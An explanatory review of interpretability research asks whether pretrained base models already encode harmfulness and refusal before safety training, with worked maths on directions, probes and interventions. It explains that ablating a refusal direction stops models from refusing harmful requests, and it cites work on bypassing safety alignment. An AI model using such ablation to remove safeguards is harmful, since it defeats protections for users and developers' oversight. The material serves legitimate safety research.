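# Harmfulness and refusal representations in pretrained language models before safety training

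## Base models, post-training and directions in activation space

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build chat assistants from such networks in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called the base model. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant, called the instruct model or chat model. Post-training usually includes teaching the model to refuse requests for things like malware or weapon instructions.

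Although pretraining does not reward a model for declining requests, it may still teach the model to recognize harmful ones. The web contains a great deal of text about crime and danger, and about people saying no, and a model may need to represent harmfulness in its activations to predict that text well. Researchers can read and alter these activations, but they disagree about how much of an assistant's refusal was already present in the base model and how much post-training added.

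Many papers use "base" for whatever model their experiment starts from, even when that model already refuses. Results on such a model are not evidence about pretraining. For example, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) notes that Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B started from Meta's instruct model, not the pretrained one.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining minimizes one quantity, the model's average surprise at the next token:

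$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The formula applies to a question in the same way as to any other text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model from Meta, gives the correct answer, George W. Bush, but then drifts to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

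A base model continues a harmful request as it would any other text, so the continuation may be a forum reply, a second question, a news story, an answer or a refusal, depending on what its training text made likely. The categories "complied" and "refused" describe how assistants respond, so they fit a base model only loosely.

Post-training in the open models most relevant to this subject has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour a preferred response over a rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and trains it towards those that a checker marks correct. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this checker as a deterministic rule-based program.

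Lambert explains that the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the loss function used in pretraining and only masks the prompt, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. In an exercise from his book, readers fine-tune the base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute. Before fine-tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and ends them properly. This quick change suggests that the base model already had much of what an assistant needs, though the exercise concerns format and doesn't address harm.

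Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, and released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. The institute's OLMo 2 models went through the same stages in the same order. Anyone can therefore take a measurement on the base model, repeat it after each stage, and see which stage changed the result.

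### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Inside the network every token position carries a vector, a list of numbers that has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The network is a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}\!\left(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The running sum $h_t$ is the residual stream. An activation is the stream's value at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $t$. The update $\Delta$ comes from attention, which carries information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

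Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of the prompt is the first position where the network can have processed the whole request. The network also predicts the first word of its response from this position. Most work on refusal reads activations at or near it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), which applies the method to models that take images as well as text, reads activations at every layer from the final input token, which marks the start of the assistant's turn.

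### Directions and how to find them

A direction is a vector $r$ whose length does not matter. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$. The projection of an activation $h$ on the direction is the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\operatorname{proj}_r(h) = (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The number $\hat r \cdot h$ states how far along the direction the activation sits. To compare two directions, say one from a base model and one from its instruct model, researchers use cosine similarity:

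$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance but also far from 1, so papers can describe two directions with that cosine as either related or distinct.

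The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. One runs a set $A$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless prompts through the model, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) uses two small sets of prompts, with 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard dataset of them, and 128 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The resulting direction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets, which may include topic and phrasing as well as harm.

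The choice of prompts for each set also matters. Some researchers sort prompts by what they request, others by how the model responds. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of a reasoning model, uses 100 harmful instructions, all of which the model refuses, so its sets differ in both request and response. The sorting method hardly matters in an instruct model that refuses nearly everything harmful. But a base model refuses some harmful requests and gives rambling responses to others, so the two methods can yield different directions. A harmfulness direction is one along which harmful and harmless requests differ. A refusal direction is one that makes a model refuse when added and refuse less when removed. The difference in means over harmful and harmless prompts is a harmfulness direction by construction, but whether it is also a refusal direction must be tested.

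A linear probe is a second way to look for a distinction. It is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to output the probability that a prompt is harmful:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe's weights $w$ also define a direction, but it often differs from the difference in means. If individual prompts vary widely along a dimension, the probe can give that dimension little weight even when the two averages are far apart, and give more weight to a dimension where the difference is small but very consistent.

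The common measure of how well a probe or a projection separates the two kinds of prompt is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. That curve plots the share of harmful prompts a detector catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as its threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading. If $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, then, ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{x\in A}\sum_{y\in B}\mathbf{1}\left[s(x) > s(y)\right]$$

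which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figure means little on the prompts that trained the probe. In 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split 256 points in general position however one labels them, even at random, so only prompts the probe has never seen can count.

### Adding and removing a direction

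Separation alone does not establish that the model uses a direction for anything. To find that out, researchers change the activation while the model runs and watch what it writes. They can add the direction,

$$h' = h + r$$

often with a multiplier on $r$ to set the strength, or they can remove it, which the literature calls ablation:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that harmful prompts average 3 on the first axis, harmless prompts average 1, and the averages agree on the second axis. The difference in means is then $r = (2, 0)$. For a harmful prompt with activation $(3, 4)$, adding $r$ gives $(5, 4)$, and removing the component along $r$ gives $(0, 4)$. Removal sets the first coordinate to 0 for every prompt, including harmless ones, rather than moving harmful prompts to the harmless average of 1.

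The standard procedure adds the direction $r$ only at the layer it came from, at every token position, but removes it at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back in. Removing it everywhere is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights so that no part of the network can write along $r$.

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, refusal in that model depends on it. A probe can't establish either of these, even with an AUC of 1. But a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's behavior, so careful experiments repeat the intervention with control vectors. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies models that decline to answer questions about images, uses matched random directions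 and directions computed from shuffled labels as controls.

A post-trained model starts as a copy of its base model's weights, so the two have activation spaces of the same size, which should also have roughly the same layout, though this isn't guaranteed. Researchers can therefore apply a direction found in one model to the other. Forward transfer applies a direction found in the base model to the post-trained model, and backward transfer does the reverse.

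### Counting refusals

All these experiments need a way to decide whether a response is a refusal. The simplest measure is the refusal score, the share of responses that open with a stock phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

The score matches phrases, not meaning, so it counts a response that apologizes and then supplies the instructions as a refusal, but misses a curt "No, that's illegal" unless that phrase is on the list. Both errors can occur with any model, but the second is worse for base models, which have not been trained to use the polite formulas on the list. A base model that ignores the request and writes a product review also scores as not refusing, although it has given no help. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that phrase matching is less reliable for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and uses a score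 for the safety of the response instead. That score has the opposite problem, because gibberish counts as safe even though it is not a refusal.

### Prompting a model that has no chat format

Instruct models receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. A base model has had no post-training on this template, and if given a bare request, it may continue the request instead of answering it. Researchers therefore usually format the prompt as a transcript, with the request on a line labelled "User", followed by a line containing only the label "Assistant". The most likely continuation is then an assistant's reply.

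The details of the prompt format change the results. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, found that the base version of Alibaba's small Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its official chat template, while the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. They got usable output from Gemma by changing the label "model" to "assistant" and adding colons. For Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, they removed the opening paragraph normally given to its chat version, Vicuna, which describes an assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", so that the base model would not imitate this description. Their concern was reasonable, since a commenter on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* who restored the paragraph reported that a base model refused 100% of harmful requests. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims to be unable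 or confused. Another commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict far fewer moral objections from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". A base model's refusal rate therefore always depends on the prompt used to measure it. The format also affects activation measurements, because it determines which token comes last and therefore where researchers record activations.

### The single-direction finding

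The current debate starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open-source chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the paper identified a single direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this result by describing four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles. Still, the basic effect gave researchers a way to study refusal across different models.

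It also raised the question of where the direction comes from. Safety training may have created it, or may have linked an existing direction to refusal. The second possibility fits a broader idea that Lambert calls the elicitation theory, that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do. He thinks the theory probably holds only for lighter post-training recipes, and he rejects the stronger claim in the paper *LIMA* that alignment mainly teaches a model which format to use. Neither the theory nor the *LIMA* claim was specifically about refusal.

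Published conclusions about refusal differ. Kissane and colleagues concluded that in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthens a mechanism that the base model already has. Du and colleagues, whose experiments include both models, concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers only to a limited extent to the post-trained model. The first group put the chat model's direction into the base model, while the second relied on putting the base model's direction into the chat model, so both can be right about what they measured.

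## What it means for a representation to be present before safety training

The phrase "already present in the base model" covers at least four separate claims:

1. A linear probe on the base model's activations can tell harmful requests from harmless ones (decodability).
2. The direction that researchers find in the post-trained model also separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model (a shared direction).
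3. Adding or removing a direction changes the base model's behavior, for instance whether it refuses (steerability).
4. The base model refuses harmful requests with no intervention and no instruction to refuse (default refusal).

A shared direction implies decodability, since the projection onto that direction is a linear score. Default refusal implies a weak form of decodability, because a model that refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones must represent some difference between them, though a linear probe may not detect it. The other three claims, even together, do not imply default refusal.

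An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examines whether safety training learns the refusal direction from scratch or repurposes one that the base model already has. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the base model's activations and the chat model's refusal direction. They did not intervene on the base model, so their evidence supports a shared direction but doesn't establish that this direction would steer the base model. They also assumed that base models do not refuse, which *Base LLMs Refuse Too* later tested.

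### Why separation does not establish use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that a probe can decode a property that later layers never use. A flexible enough probe can even score well by exploiting noise when the activations contain no information about the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively and examined a probe for truth. They broke the probe into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each.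 The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most. The experiment tested truth in an instruct model, so its numbers don't carry over to harmfulness in base models. The methodological lesson still applies, because the probe's geometry alone could not identify the features that most affected the model's answers.

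Information can also affect a model's output when a linear probe can barely decode it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on a counting task. In the middle layers, the patches that contained the objects affected the predicted count, although linear probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, the probes decoded the count well from the same patches, but the patches no longer affected the prediction. A weak probe result on a base model is therefore poor evidence that harmfulness has no effect on the model's output.

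Interventions also have limits. Adding a direction shows how later layers respond to an activation that ordinary prompts may never produce. Removing a direction is informative only if the model already refuses some prompts. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used 60 AdvBench prompts to compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer of OLMo 2 1B, for the base model and each released post-training checkpoint, then removed the vector and had a judge model classify the responses. Removal barely changed the base model's refusal rate, but that rate was already very low, so it could not have fallen much. Testing whether a base model can be made to refuse requires adding the direction.

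### A two-dimensional example

An invented pair of models makes the distinctions concrete. Each activation has two coordinates, harm and refusal, and a model refuses when the refusal coordinate exceeds 3. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests average (4, 0.5) in the base model and (4, 6) in the trained one, so post-training has left the harm coordinate alone and raised the refusal coordinate. Since the harmless average is zero, the differences in means are simply

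$$r_B = (4,\ 0.5), \qquad r_T = (4,\ 6)$$

and their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(r_B, r_T) = \frac{4\cdot 4 + 0.5\cdot 6}{\sqrt{16.25}\,\sqrt{52}} \approx 0.65$$

Harmfulness is easy to decode in the base model, because the harm coordinate averages 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The trained direction also separates the base model's activations, with average projections of 2.6 and 0. This gap equals the length of $r_B$ (about 4.03) multiplied by its cosine with the trained direction, so it adds no information about whether the base model uses the representation.

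The interventions give these results:

| Intervention | Average activation afterwards | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Add $r_T$ to harmless requests in the base model | (4, 6) | Yes |
| Add $r_B$ to harmless requests in the trained model | (4, 0.5) | No |
| Remove $r_T$ from harmful requests in the trained model | (0, 0) | No |
| Remove $r_B$ from harmful requests in the trained model | (−0.7, 5.4) | Yes |

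The last row follows from the removal formula:

$$(4, 6) - (\hat r_B\cdot(4,6))\,\hat r_B \approx (4, 6) - 4.71\times(0.992,\ 0.124) \approx (-0.7,\ 5.4)$$

The base direction points almost entirely along the harm axis, so removing it erases the harm coordinate and barely touches refusal.

This base model meets the criteria for decodability, a shared direction and steerability, but its refusal coordinate is 0.5, so it does not refuse a typical harmful request. The same pair of models can therefore pass the backward test and fail both forward tests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports this asymmetry for refusal in real models.

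Suppose the refusal coordinates of individual requests follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The base model would then refuse about 5% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the trained model would refuse about 98% of harmful ones. Because default refusal is a rate, a paper that reports "base models refuse" and one that reports "base models don't refuse" may have measured similar rates.

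The result of an addition test also depends on how much of the direction is added. Adding seven times $r_B$ to a harmless request in the trained model gives (28, 3.5), which crosses the threshold, so the forward addition test now passes. But this raises the harm coordinate to seven times its usual value for harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* multiplied its directions by an adjustable coefficient, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added its directions at their natural length, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

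### Created, sharpened, repurposed or reoriented

Post-training can change a refusal direction in four ways, and distinguishing them requires combining measurements. In the table below, the cosine compares the base and trained directions at the same layer and token position.

| Outcome | Cosine | Separation of base activations along the trained direction | Trained direction added to base model | Base direction added to trained model |
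|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | Near 0 | None | No refusal | No refusal |
| Sharpened | Near 1 | Present, but smaller than in the trained model | Refusal | Refusal |
| Repurposed | Near 1 | Present | No refusal | Refusal |
| Reoriented | Clearly below 1 | Partial | Depends on the base model | Weak or none |

Post-training creates a direction if the base model has no counterpart to it. Under the strict test, base activations do not separate along the direction, and adding it to the base model does not cause refusal at any strength that leaves the text coherent. A low cosine similarity to the base model's direction is not enough, because reorienting an existing direction also lowers the similarity. In the invented example, the base model already refuses when the second coordinate is high, so post-training did not create that response.

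A direction is sharpened if it keeps its orientation while harmful and harmless requests move further apart along it. If the harmful average in the example had gone from (4, 0.5) to (48, 6), the cosine would be exactly 1 and the trained model would refuse purely because of the larger separation. Raw distance is a poor measure of this, because activations can grow in size without separating any better. A fairer measure divides the distance between the averages by the spread of individual requests:

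$$d = \frac{\hat r\cdot(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of each set and $s$ is the typical standard deviation of the projections within a set. Sharpening should raise $d$ on prompts not used to compute the direction, and transfer should work both ways.

Repurposing keeps the direction but gives it a new effect on the output. Suppose both models in the example have the base model's averages, and post-training changes only the rule, so that the trained model refuses when the first coordinate, harm, exceeds 3. Every probe and cosine then gives identical results in the two models, so only an intervention can detect this kind of change. For example, adding (4, 0.5) to a harmless request makes the trained model refuse but does not change the base model's output.

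Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a real case, though for a different behavior, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in base Llama 3.1 8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained from it to reason at length. They ran both models on the same texts, written by the reasoning model, and computed a direction in each from tokens shortly before a backtrack. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding the reasoning model's own direction, as measured by the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Neither direction had that effect in the base model. Forward transfer therefore works here and backward transfer fails, the reverse of the two-dimensional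 example.

Ward and colleagues compared the base direction with several controls, including random noise and a direction from deductive reasoning steps. The base direction had a clearly larger effect than any of them, though random noise also had some effect. They also checked that the base direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". But it was active throughout the text and tracked actual backtracking poorly, so they suspected that it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. Their evidence covers one pair of models, and it supports the claim that repurposing can happen more strongly than any claim about how common it is.

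*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found a similar asymmetry for factual knowledge. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from a true statement to see whether the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The researchers concluded that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones.

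Finally, a direction is reoriented if the base model has one that separates harmful from harmless requests, but the trained model's direction points elsewhere. The original two-dimensional example is such a case, with a cosine of 0.65 between the two directions. The change is simpler along the example's underlying axes, where the harm component stays the same and the refusal component grows from 0.5 to 6. If harm and refusal also have separate directions in real models, as some evidence suggests, a reoriented difference in means may result from strengthening only one of them.

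No agreed cutoff separates a cosine "near 1" from one "clearly below 1". One practical test is to compute the direction twice within one model, from two different samples of prompts, and compare the cosine between models with the cosine between samples. The truthfulness direction is another reference point, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that post-training left it nearly unchanged. The base model's truthfulness direction flipped the "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers of the Llama 3.1 8B SFT and instruct models about as well as their own directions did. Across six datasets, the effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

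The token position where a direction is measured can also change the cosine. For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues chose the best-performing position in each model, which was the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last token in the instruct model. Some of the difference between those two directions may come from the choice of position rather than from training.

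The conclusion can depend on the choice of layer. Suppose the averages in the two-dimensional example describe a late layer, and that at an earlier layer harmful requests average (4, 0.5) in both models. Between the two layers, the trained model adds 1.375 times the harm coordinate to the refusal coordinate, raising the refusal coordinate from 0.5 to 6, while the base model adds nothing. Adding the base direction at the early layer then makes the trained model refuse a harmless request but has no effect on the base model. Post-training has therefore repurposed the direction at the early layer and reoriented it at the late layer.

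## Evidence that base models separate harmful from harmless requests

Of the four claims about base models, the claim that harmfulness can be decoded from them is the weakest and has the most evidence. Probes trained on pretrained checkpoints from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen families classify new prompts as harmful or harmless with over 95% accuracy when the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. They are less accurate when the harmless prompts sound dangerous, and one group that used a different measure found no separation in base models.

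### A classifier at every layer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of base and chat models and compared the results layer by layer. They reasoned that if a weak classifier can sort prompts using a model's activations, the model must already have distinguished them. One classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The other was a small neural network with 100 neurons. Only the SVM tests linear decodability, because the network can also learn curved boundaries.

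The models came from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so it adds no new base model. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues randomly selected 500 samples and kept 30% for testing. They trained both classifiers separately at every layer, using the activation at the last token. They ran the prompts with and without the official chat format.

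Both classifiers scored close to random guessing on the embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. The base models and chat models gave about the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues concluded that language models learn "ethical concepts" during pretraining, and that safety training then connects these concepts to refusal.

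Zhou and colleagues plot their base-model results as curves. They print layer-by-layer numbers for aligned models, on a harder task with three classes: harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to slip past safety training. Guessing would score about 33%. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the SVM scored 31% on the embeddings, 85% after the first layer, 98% after the third and 99% after the sixth. Accuracy rose more slowly in Llama 3 70B Instruct, to 72%, 82% and 97% after the same three layers. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since accuracy in Llama 2 70B Chat had already reached 97% after the third layer.

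A chat template puts the same token at the end of every prompt, so the embedding at that position is identical for all of them and no classifier could beat chance there. The poor result on the embeddings is therefore not proof that the classifiers cannot overfit, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as such. In a better control, they assigned arbitrary labels to the harmless prompts and trained the classifiers to predict these. In most of the chat models accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. In the Mistral and Llama 3 chat models it averaged around 66% when the prompts were in chat format, which should not happen with random labels and held-out prompts. The researchers suggest that the type of attention in these models might be responsible, but they did not test this. The main result probably survives, because 66% is still far below 95%.

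The word "ethical" is harder to defend, because the classifiers may be detecting some feature of the prompts other than harm. In a further check on the chat models, the same classifiers distinguished harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude 3 Opus, with an average accuracy of around 95% across layers. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the activations of pretrained models differ reliably between its harmful and harmless prompt collections.

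Zhou and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for what base models lack. This technique applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama 2 7B Chat, layers from about 16 to 24 produced words of agreement for harmless prompts and words of apology or prohibition for harmful ones. In the base version, both kinds of prompt produced the same formatting words, such as "answer". The base versions of Falcon 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B behaved similarly. The base models' activations therefore distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but the models did not turn that distinction into the opening of a refusal.

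### Llama 3 8B before and after refusal training

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a paper mainly about why models forget safety training. They probed the base model Llama 3 8B and two models they had fine-tuned from it on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. One was trained to answer the harmful instructions with fixed refusal sentences. The other, which they call NEST (naturalness-enhanced safety targets), was trained to explain why each request was harmful and steer the user elsewhere.

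They then took 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model generated any text. They trained a logistic-regression probe on these activations with five-fold cross-validation, fitting it five times on four fifths of the prompts and testing it each time on a different remaining fifth. The table shows the probe results alongside the three models' behavior on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe responses.

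| Model | Probe accuracy at early, middle and final layers | AdvBench responses flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3 8B | About 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Fine-tuned on fixed refusals | About 99.7% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned on NEST responses | About 99.7% | 35.6% |

An accuracy of 99.7% on 600 prompts means about two mistakes. The three models behave very differently, but a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in all of them. The base model therefore distinguished these prompts without refusal training.

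The accuracy is too close to 100% to show whether fine-tuning pushed the two groups further apart. The contrast is also easy, because every harmful prompt came from one dataset and every harmless prompt from another. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the probe may be using source, topic or phrasing. They claim only that the distinction between these two sets of inputs stays accessible after safety training.

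### Harder prompts, layers and model size

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with prompts that are much harder to sort. The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts containing the same words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos fed the prompts in as raw text, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and trained a logistic-regression probe on one layer. He tested each probe only on types of prompt it had not seen in training, so a probe tested on questions about killing had been trained on other subjects.

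Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse too much. He used 655 prompts that the benchmark's moderation judged toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but were judged safe. None of these prompts were in the probes' training data. For comparison, he trained separate probes on the developers' instruct versions of the same models. The table gives each probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing) and the layer he used for OR-Bench.

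| Base model | Layer, counted from 0 | XSTest, base | XSTest, instruct | OR-Bench, base | OR-Bench, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 18 of 28 | 0.878 | 0.899 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 of 48 | 0.899 | 0.951 | 0.702 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43 of 64 | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.840 | 0.871 |

The base models do well on XSTest, where the vocabulary is less of a clue to whether a prompt is harmful. They do clearly worse on OR-Bench, where the probe on base Llama 3.1 8B barely beats a classifier that sees only the text of the prompts, which scores 0.640. When Tsatsos replaced the dangerous-sounding safe prompts with 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, the AUC rose to between 0.944 and 0.998. Zhang and colleagues used a similar contrast, which explains much of the gap between their 99.7% and the figures in the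 table. The result depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts, so no single number describes how well base models detect harm.

The instruct models separate the prompts slightly better than the base models on XSTest, by 0.02 to 0.05. On OR-Bench the gain is larger for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, small for Qwen2.5 32B and slightly negative for the mathematics model. Post-training therefore seems to sharpen the distinction in most cases, and more so on hard prompts, but most of it was already present in the base models. Tsatsos ran the instruct models without their chat format, which may understate how well they separate the prompts.

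Zhou and colleagues' classifiers passed 95% accuracy within the first few layers, but the layers Tsatsos chose were mostly in the second half of the network. Tsatsos chose each layer by how well a difference-in-means direction separated the training prompts. The layers likely differ because ordinary harmful prompts contain words that signal harm, which the first few layers can pass to the last token, while the network has to combine the meanings of several words to tell a Python process from a person. Neither study tested this explanation.

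The choice of layer matters little within a broad range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer varied from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. When he fixed one layer per model in advance, the XSTest AUC of the four base models changed by at most 0.02.

Larger models do not always do better. The 32-billion-parameter model has the highest AUC on both test sets, but Qwen2.5 14B scores below Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest and below the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on OR-Bench. The models also differ in training data, and Tsatsos compressed the largest one to 4 bits per weight to fit it in memory, so comparing these four models cannot establish how size affects the distinction. The XSTest figures are also somewhat more uncertain because the training sets behind them overlap heavily.

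In addition to the probe results, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 base models of four sizes, neurons later tied to refusal already activate on harmful words in a prompt.

### Why one comparison found no separation

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, examined the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B and concluded instead that pretrained models "lack the ability to differentiate between normal and malicious queries". But Zhou and colleagues' classifiers also worked on base Llama models, and Zhang and colleagues' probe made almost no mistakes on base Llama 3 8B.

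Li and colleagues compared queries' hidden vectors directly, without training a probe. They placed every query in the same template and took the vector at the last token from each layer. They then drew many random pairs, some of two normal queries and others of one normal and one malicious query, and computed the average cosine similarity for each type of pair at each layer. In aligned models, the two averages agreed in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, which the researchers called safety layers. In the base models, the two averages stayed together at every layer, so the researchers attributed the safety layers entirely to alignment.

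The trouble is that cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and harmfulness may be a small part of a vector. An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose every activation contains a shared part of length 10, which is the same for all prompts, and an individual part of length 5, which points in an unrelated direction for each prompt. Harmful prompts have an additional component of length 1 along one fixed direction. If all these parts are perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarities are

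$$\text{normal–normal: } \frac{100}{125} = 0.800, \qquad \text{normal–malicious: } \frac{100}{\sqrt{125}\,\sqrt{126}} \approx 0.797$$

The corresponding angles are 36.9 and 37.2 degrees. On a plot of averages, with the usual scatter between pairs, nobody would notice the difference.

A linear probe avoids this problem. If the individual part, which has length 5, spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation along any single direction is only about $5/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.08$. The harmful component has length 1, about 13 times as large, so a flat boundary perpendicular to it separates the two groups perfectly. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the real margin would be smaller, but the gap between the two methods remains.

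Suppose post-training lengthens the harmful component from 1 to 5. The normal–malicious cosine falls to 0.73 and the angle grows to 43.1 degrees, about 6 degrees wider than the angle between two normal queries. The curves separate visibly, as they do in Li and colleagues' aligned models, although the two kinds of query could already be classified perfectly in this example's base model. Li and colleagues note that cosine similarity discards part of the information in the vectors, but they raise this as a difficulty in locating the safety layers, not as a reason to doubt their result on base models.

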